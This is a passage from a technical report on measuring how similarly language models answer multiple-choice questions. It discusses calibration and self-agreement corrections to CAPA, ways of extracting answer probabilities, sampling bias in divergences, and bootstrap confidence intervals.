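The increases for the five real pairs fit this explanation. If tuning only made models sharper, each model would contribute the same factor to the increase in every pair. Factors of about 1.35 for each Falcon model, 3 for Llama and 4.5 for Mistral come within roughly 10% of all five increases. Fitting three factors to five increases is a weak test, though, and shared tuning data could produce a similar pattern. Discrete CAPA for the same pairs would be much more informative, because if it rose as well, sharpness couldn't be the whole explanation.

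Discrete CAPA also rises with capability in the broader trend, so sharpness can't fully explain that trend, but it could explain part of the slope. Goel and colleagues found a steeper rise among tuned models than among base models, but they report that comparison only for CAPA with probabilities.

### Recalibrating first

The most direct remedy is to fit a temperature for each model on questions with known answers, then calculate CAPA on different questions. In the constructed example, the models are right half the time, so calibration brings their top-1 probability to 0.50. This takes a temperature of about 1.2 before tuning and 2.6 after. CAPA is then 0.025 in both cases, so the apparent effect of tuning disappears.

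This makes models more comparable, but it also squeezes the values into a narrow range near zero, where sampling noise matters more. A single temperature also can't correct both overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, and on hard questions confidence can far exceed accuracy. Michael and colleagues asked models to estimate how long a person would live and to state their confidence that the estimate was close enough. On the strictest version of the task, the average confidence was 34.2%, while the average chance of being right was 9.6%. Stated confidences are different from option probabilities, but a temperature fitted to both easy and hard questions could likewise leave models overconfident on the hard ones, where shared errors are most common.

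When labelled questions are scarce, a tuned model's base version can help correct its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues that uses the base model's better-calibrated probabilities to guide the correction. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses the base model and needs no labels. Outside researchers can seldom apply either method to closed models, because developers rarely release the base versions. A simpler check is to choose temperatures that give all the models the same average top-1 probability. This doesn't calibrate the models, but it tests whether a difference in average sharpness explains a difference in CAPA, and it needs no answer key beyond the one CAPA already uses.

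Recalibration is a mistake when measuring how often two deployed models will give the same answer. Users receive answers from the overconfident distributions, at whatever temperature the developer has set, so CAPA calculated from recalibrated probabilities does not describe the models they are using.

### Dividing by self-agreement

Another option is to divide a pair's CAPA by the geometric mean of the two self-agreements:

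CAPA(1, 2) / √(CAPA(1, 1) · CAPA(2, 2))

Any model then scores 1 with itself. In the constructed example, the result from unrounded inputs is 0.25 both before tuning (0.036 / 0.14) and afterwards (0.153 / 0.61), the same as discrete CAPA. The division completely removes the effect of sharpness here because the two models have the same mean correct probability and each is equally confident on every question. If the means differ, some of the effect can remain. Models P and Q always choose the same answer but score 0.99 with each other instead of 1.

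For two-option questions and models with equal means, the ratio is the ordinary correlation between the models' probabilities for the correct option. This makes it easy to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities change by similar amounts. In the two-question example, the ratio is 0.21 / √(0.49 × 0.09) = 1.00, even though model 1's probability falls by 0.7 and model 2's by only 0.3. With only two questions, any two quantities that both fall from one to the next are perfectly correlated. The ratio is also unstable when either model's self-agreement is close to zero, as it is for weak models that spread their probability evenly, and undefined when it is exactly zero. A small error in model 2's self-agreement of 0.09 would change the ratio far more than the same error in model 1's 0.49.

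### Reporting discrete CAPA as well

Discrete CAPA can be computed from the same distributions, and changing the temperature doesn't affect it. If both versions of CAPA are higher for one group of models than for another, the difference doesn't depend on confidence. If only the version with probabilities is higher, the first thing to check is whether the two groups' distributions differ in sharpness.

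Discrete CAPA can't replace the probabilistic version, because it treats a preference of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. The two models in the three-question example are nearly the same. Their CAPA is 0.19 and their self-agreements are both 0.21, so they score 0.93 by the ratio above. But their discrete CAPA is −0.50, which would normally suggest that they make opposite mistakes. The negative value comes from two questions on which their probabilities differ by 0.10.

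## Obtaining the probabilities and judging the uncertainty

So far, this report has taken the answer distributions as given. In practice, a researcher has to get them from the model, and different methods give different distributions for the same model and question. Some methods sample the model repeatedly, which adds random error that distorts divergences far more than it distorts CAPA.

### Letters, option texts and first tokens

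The usual method reads the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to 1. This assumes that the model's reply will begin with an option letter. Suppose the model gives 0.95 to "The" and 0.03, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 to A, B, C and D. Rescaling turns the last four into 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which looks like an ordinary answer distribution but comes from only 5% of the model's probability.

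*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that reading a model's answer from its first token can fail. The most likely first token may not be a letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may be a letter that doesn't refer to an option, as in "A possible answer could be C". The paper proposes writing the start of the reply for the model, ending in "my answer is:", and reading the next token. With this prefix, measured accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 68.9% to 69.1% for Qwen2 7B. Without it, any measure of agreement between the two models would have relied on answers from Gemma that scored not far above guessing.

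Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the first-token choices of six chat models with the answers the models actually wrote. On MMLU the two differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. On opinion questions, which the models often refused to answer, the mismatch reached 66.2%. After a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time. These are old models, and the larger Llamas had fewer mismatches, so the rates may be much lower for newer models. Still, comparing first-token choices with a sample of written answers takes little work.

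Scoring the full text of each option avoids relying on the option letters, but it tends to favor shorter options because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token option gets 0.25 and a four-token option gets 0.0625. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead gives both options 0.5.

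Rewording a prompt can also shift probability between phrases with the same meaning. In an example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, but after the prompt is reworded it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. If the rest of the distribution stays the same, the total variation between the two distributions is 0.25. Adding the probabilities of the two phrases, which mean the same thing here, gives 0.60 both times and a total variation of zero.

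The probability of a fixed answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took written answers from five open models on four datasets and computed the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities in different contexts. The average was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.57 to 0.76. No single rescaling of the scores, such as the recalibration described earlier, can undo a change in ranking. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, so two models compared under different instructions may appear to differ only because of those instructions.

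### Stated probabilities

A researcher can also ask the model to write out its probabilities, for example "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 25%". This works with any model, but it measures something different from the letter probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two for three open models on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The two methods gave the same most likely option on only 56 to 68% of questions. The letter probabilities were also far more concentrated, with an average entropy (a measure of spread) between 0.17 and 0.51, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated distributions and 0.77 for the people surveyed.

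Liu and colleagues treat letter probabilities as the model's behaviour and stated probabilities as the model's knowledge of a group's opinions. They equate letter probabilities with behaviour because a model that always writes its most likely token will answer with the most probable letter. That holds only if the reply begins with a letter, and the mismatches found by Wang and colleagues show that it may not. When two models are compared, stated distributions would tend to give both a lower divergence and a lower sum of products simply because they are flat.

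The gap can be larger when there are many possible answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.3 70B chose a flight destination, either by naming one airport in each of many runs or by stating a distribution over airports. The JS divergence between the distribution of repeated choices and the stated distribution was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1. The repeated choices fell on very few airports at both temperatures.

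Stated probabilities are also coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites Xiong and colleagues' finding that stated confidence falls mostly between 80 and 100%, in multiples of five. Rounding an unlikely option down to 0% can make KL divergence infinite.

A change of method may affect rankings less than it affects the values. *BehaviorBench* (2026) scored models on how well they predicted distributions of human behaviour, once from repeated individual answers and once from distributions the models stated directly. The two rankings were positively correlated, although the stated distributions tended to be more accurate.

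### Which commercial models return token probabilities

Anyone who can run a model's weights can read every probability it outputs. Access to the probabilities of closed models is shrinking. Liu and colleagues obtained token probabilities from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the three leading American developers mostly withhold them for their newest models.

- OpenAI: in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users obtained probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off in the requests they posted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, that model's reasoning settings run from "low" to "max", with no way to turn reasoning off. EvoLink, which sells access to the model, lists token probabilities among the features OpenAI removed.
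- Anthropic: Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page covers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.
- Google: J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities but the two newer models did not. The reply was that 3.X models no longer return them.

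Services that return probabilities usually give them only for the few most likely tokens. An option missing from the list can't be more likely than the last token on it, so if the last of five listed tokens has a probability of 0.01, each missing option has at most 0.01. Setting those missing probabilities to zero then hardly affects CAPA, but it can make KL divergence infinite.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens, and leaves out cases where the total is below 0.90 when an analysis needs the whole distribution. This check is sensible, but it is more likely to exclude cases where a model spreads its probability over many answers. The remaining cases therefore overrepresent confident answers, and CAPA computed on them may differ from CAPA on the full test.

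### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and its final letter probabilities depend on that chain. Suppose 60% of a model's chains end in A and 40% in B, and at the end of each chain the model gives the chosen letter a probability of 0.99 and the other letter 0.01. To a researcher who looks at only one chain, the model appears nearly certain. Averaged over chains, however, its probability for A is only 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

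*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines the overall answer distribution as a sum over all possible reasoning chains, each weighted by its probability. This is different from the distribution the model gives when it answers without reasoning. The answer distribution also changes within a single chain, so a reading taken halfway through can differ from one taken at the end. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks it from the question alone through each step of the reasoning.

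We can estimate observed agreement from a sample of chains, since listing every chain is impossible. We draw one chain from each model independently, multiply the two resulting probabilities for each option, and add up the products. Averaged over many pairs of chains, this sum approaches the observed agreement between the models' overall distributions, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

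If two identical models behave as above, their chains end in the same letter 52% of the time, and the sum of products in those cases is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.980. In the other 48% of cases, it is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.020. The weighted average is 0.519, which equals the sum of products for the overall distributions, 0.598² + 0.402².

Averaging JS divergence over the same pairs gives 0.44 bits, because the divergence is 0 when the chains end in the same letter and 0.92 bits when they don't. The true value is 0, since the models are identical. JS divergence can only fall or stay the same when chains are averaged before the comparison, so averaging it over single chains overstates the difference whenever the chains vary in a way the overall distributions don't. It is better to average each model's distributions over many chains and then compute one divergence, although some error remains.

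### Estimating agreement from sampled answers

When a service returns only text, an evaluator can use sampled answers instead of the probabilities to estimate agreement. The evaluator asks each model the same question several times and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. The share of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of Σ p1·p2. In the earlier example, one model answered A twice and B three times, and the other answered A once, B twice and C twice. Of the 25 pairs, 8 match, so the estimate is 0.32.

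Estimating self-agreement takes more care, because an answer always matches itself. The first model's five answers form ten distinct pairs, of which four match (one pair of As and three pairs of Bs), so the estimate is 0.40. Counting all 25 ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself, would wrongly give 13 matches, or 0.52. Including these self-pairs adds (1 − s)/n to the estimate on average, where n is the number of answers and s is the true self-match rate.

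One sampled answer per question from each model is enough to estimate CAPA if there are many questions. The share of matching answers estimates observed agreement, and each model's share of right answers estimates its mean correct probability. The calculation is the same as for discrete CAPA, but the result estimates CAPA with probabilities because the answers are random draws instead of top-1 answers. The same calculation gives discrete CAPA at temperature zero, so recording the temperature is essential.

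Some services fix the temperature. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the interface that Anthropic describes rejects any temperature below 1 and caps higher values at 1, so every answer is a draw at temperature 1. To find a top-1 answer, a researcher would have to ask repeatedly and take the most common reply, which is unreliable when two options are nearly tied.

A single answer gives little information about any one question. Yang and colleagues found that questions on which one sampled response was wrong had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1. Sampling more answers helps, but less than the number of pairs suggests. On question 1 of the two-question example, the 25 pairs from five answers per model are about as informative as seven independent pairs, because each answer appears in five of them. If more questions are available, using the extra requests on them is usually better, because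 this reduces the error from the choice of questions as well as the error from sampling.

All of this assumes independent draws. Garcia-Lorite and Merino start each run in a new session without earlier context, but point out that nobody outside the company can verify that a closed model's runs are independent. If a service stored and reused an earlier reply, the measured self-agreement would be too high.

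### Why divergences need more samples

Suppose two identical models each give two options 0.5 and 0.5, and a researcher draws one answer from each. Half the time the answers match, the two estimated distributions are identical, and the JS divergence is 0. Half the time they differ and it is 1 bit. The mean is 0.5 bits, although the true value is 0. Repeating this on a thousand questions only makes the wrong average more precise. More draws per question do help:

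| Draws per model and question | Mean estimate of Σ p1·p2 | Mean JS divergence (bits) | Mean total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| True value | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With n samples, the bias of JS divergence shrinks roughly as 1/n, but the bias of total variation shrinks only as 1/√n. The bias of JS divergence also grows with the number of possible answers, so open-ended tasks need far more samples than two-option questions.

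Sampling noise tends to raise the estimated divergence, and a bootstrap, which resamples the collected answers to see how much a result varies, doesn't correct this. Resampling adds more noise, so the resampled divergences tend to be even higher. A useful check is to split one model's answers at random into two halves and compute the divergence between them. If the divergence between two different models, computed from samples the same size as those halves, is no larger, the data show no difference between the models.

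The squared distance between two distributions avoids the bias, because it consists only of match rates:

Σ (p1 − p2)² = Σ p1² + Σ p2² − 2·Σ p1·p2

We can estimate the first two terms from distinct pairs of answers from each model, and the third from pairs with one answer from each model. If the models are identical, the estimates of squared distance average zero, although a single estimate may be negative. However, squared distance is less familiar than JS divergence and has no equally direct meaning in terms of information.

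### Confidence intervals for error consistency

Even exact probabilities leave the uncertainty that comes from using a limited set of questions. Klein and colleagues studied this for error consistency, which researchers had usually reported without any interval. Their method is a bootstrap over questions:

1. From a test of N questions, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
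2. Keep the two models' results on each question together, and recompute error consistency.
3. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

The intervals are wide. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, they still spanned about 0.2 with 400 questions. The earlier pair of models, with 90 and 80 right answers out of 100, had an error consistency of 0.31. A standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.54, which barely excludes 0, the value expected for two unrelated models. With the same proportions on 1,000 questions, the interval would be about 0.23 to 0.38.

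Error consistency values become unreliable when either model is nearly perfect. If a model makes a single error in 100 questions, 37% of the resamples leave that question out, so the model appears perfect in them and error consistency is zero. Klein and colleagues found that, for this reason, resampled values fell below the true value when accuracy was near the top or bottom of its range. They recommend at least 1,000 questions, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

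They also give a significance test, which simulates pairs of unrelated models with accuracies close to the observed ones and counts how often their error consistency is at least as far from zero as the observed value.

The intervals supported the broad conclusions of published work but not the finer ones. One benchmark compares 52 vision networks with people on distorted pictures. People were clearly more consistent with one another than the networks were with people, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour, one model was clearly best on error consistency, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

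Overlapping intervals don't prove that two networks are equally consistent with people, however. All the networks saw the same pictures, so much of the noise is shared and cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. An interval for the difference, computed on the same resampled questions, tests this directly. Rankings of the 52 networks were in fact fairly stable. The average rank correlation between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88 on Kendall's scale, which means that about 94% of pairs kept their order. (Klein and colleagues put this at 88%, but Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.)

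### The copying model

To simulate pairs with a chosen error consistency, Klein and colleagues use the copying interpretation from the first section, in which one model copies a share c of the other's results and is otherwise independent. Error consistency is c when the accuracies are equal. When they differ, it is

c × (1 − Σ P1²) / (1 − Σ P1·P2)

Here P1 and P2 are the shares of right and wrong answers for models 1 and 2 respectively, the sums run over "right" and "wrong", and model 2 copies model 1.

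For the models with 90 and 80 right answers, Σ P1·P2 is the chance agreement of 0.74. If the weaker model copies the stronger, Σ P1² is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, the fraction is 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69, and an error consistency of 0.31 corresponds to copying 44% of the results. If the stronger copies the weaker, Σ P2² is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the fraction is 0.32 / 0.26 = 1.23, and the same error consistency corresponds to copying 25%. So error consistency can't be converted into a share of copied results without specifying which model copies the other.

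The fraction is 1 whenever the model being copied is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend a test on which people, the reference for vision networks, get half the pictures right. This fits poorly with their other advice to aim for an accuracy of about 75%. With a reference at 75% and a network at 90%, the fraction is 1.25. A researcher who wants to interpret values as copying should choose the harder test, but either test will do for finding out whether two values differ.

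### What changes with probabilities

Klein and colleagues say their considerations also apply to CAPA, and that the bootstrap works for it in principle. For each resample, we draw whole questions, keeping the two answer distributions for a question together, and recompute observed agreement and the two mean correct probabilities. If the distributions come from several chains or sampled answers, these should also stay with their question, so that resampling captures the sampling noise too.

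CAPA can be interpreted as the fraction of questions on which one model copies another only after it is divided by the copied model's self-agreement, as in the previous section. Suppose one model has exactly the other's answer distribution on a random 30% of questions and is unrelated to it on the rest, with the same mean correct probability. CAPA is then 0.3 times the copied model's self-agreement. If the copied model is model 1 in the two-question example, whose self-agreement is 0.49, CAPA is about 0.15, and dividing by 0.49 recovers the 30%.

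Intervals for CAPA are often narrower than for discrete CAPA, but the evidence isn't always stronger. If two models each give 0.6 to their choice on every two-option question, the sum of products is 0.52 when the choices match and 0.48 when they differ, instead of the 1 and 0 used in discrete CAPA. The interval for observed agreement is 25 times narrower, but the excess over chance is also 25 times smaller, so the evidence is no stronger. Probabilities improve precision only when sharpness varies between questions. Near-ties then count for little, and a small change in the prompt that reverses one hardly affects the result.

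Using probabilities also reduces the problem that arises when accuracy is near perfect, but doesn't solve it. A resample can omit a model's only error, but the model's mean correct probability will still be below 1, so CAPA won't be exactly zero. However, the denominator, 1 − chance agreement, is still tiny. If two models have a mean correct probability of 0.98 on two-option questions, the denominator is 0.039, and an error of 0.004 in observed agreement changes CAPA by 0.1.

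Resampling questions measures the uncertainty about particular models. A claim about models in general, such as that CAPA rises with capability, also depends on which models the researchers included. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs but only 38 models, each of which appeared in 37 pairs, so they resampled models instead of pairs. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, but the interval for that correlation excluded zero on only four.

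### What to report

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for studies of confidence. A comparison between two models needs a similar checklist, because most of the choices above can change the result even when the models stay the same.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, and any compression |
| Questions | 1,200 questions with four options each, options shuffled once, same order for both models |
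| Prompt | Full text, including the chat template and any prefix |
| How the probabilities were obtained | Letters A to D, rescaled to sum to 1 |
| Probability outside the options | 2% on average; no questions left out |
| Reasoning and sampling | Medium effort, eight chains per question, temperature 1, new session each time |
| Measure | CAPA, with discrete CAPA and both self-agreements; for a divergence, the base of the logarithm |
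| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 10,000 resamples of whole questions |

It also helps to publish each model's distribution or sampled answers for every question, along with the answer key. Brain-Score had kept only summary scores, so Klein and colleagues couldn't resample the networks' real responses. They had to simulate responses with the copying model and guess each network's accuracy from the range its score allowed.
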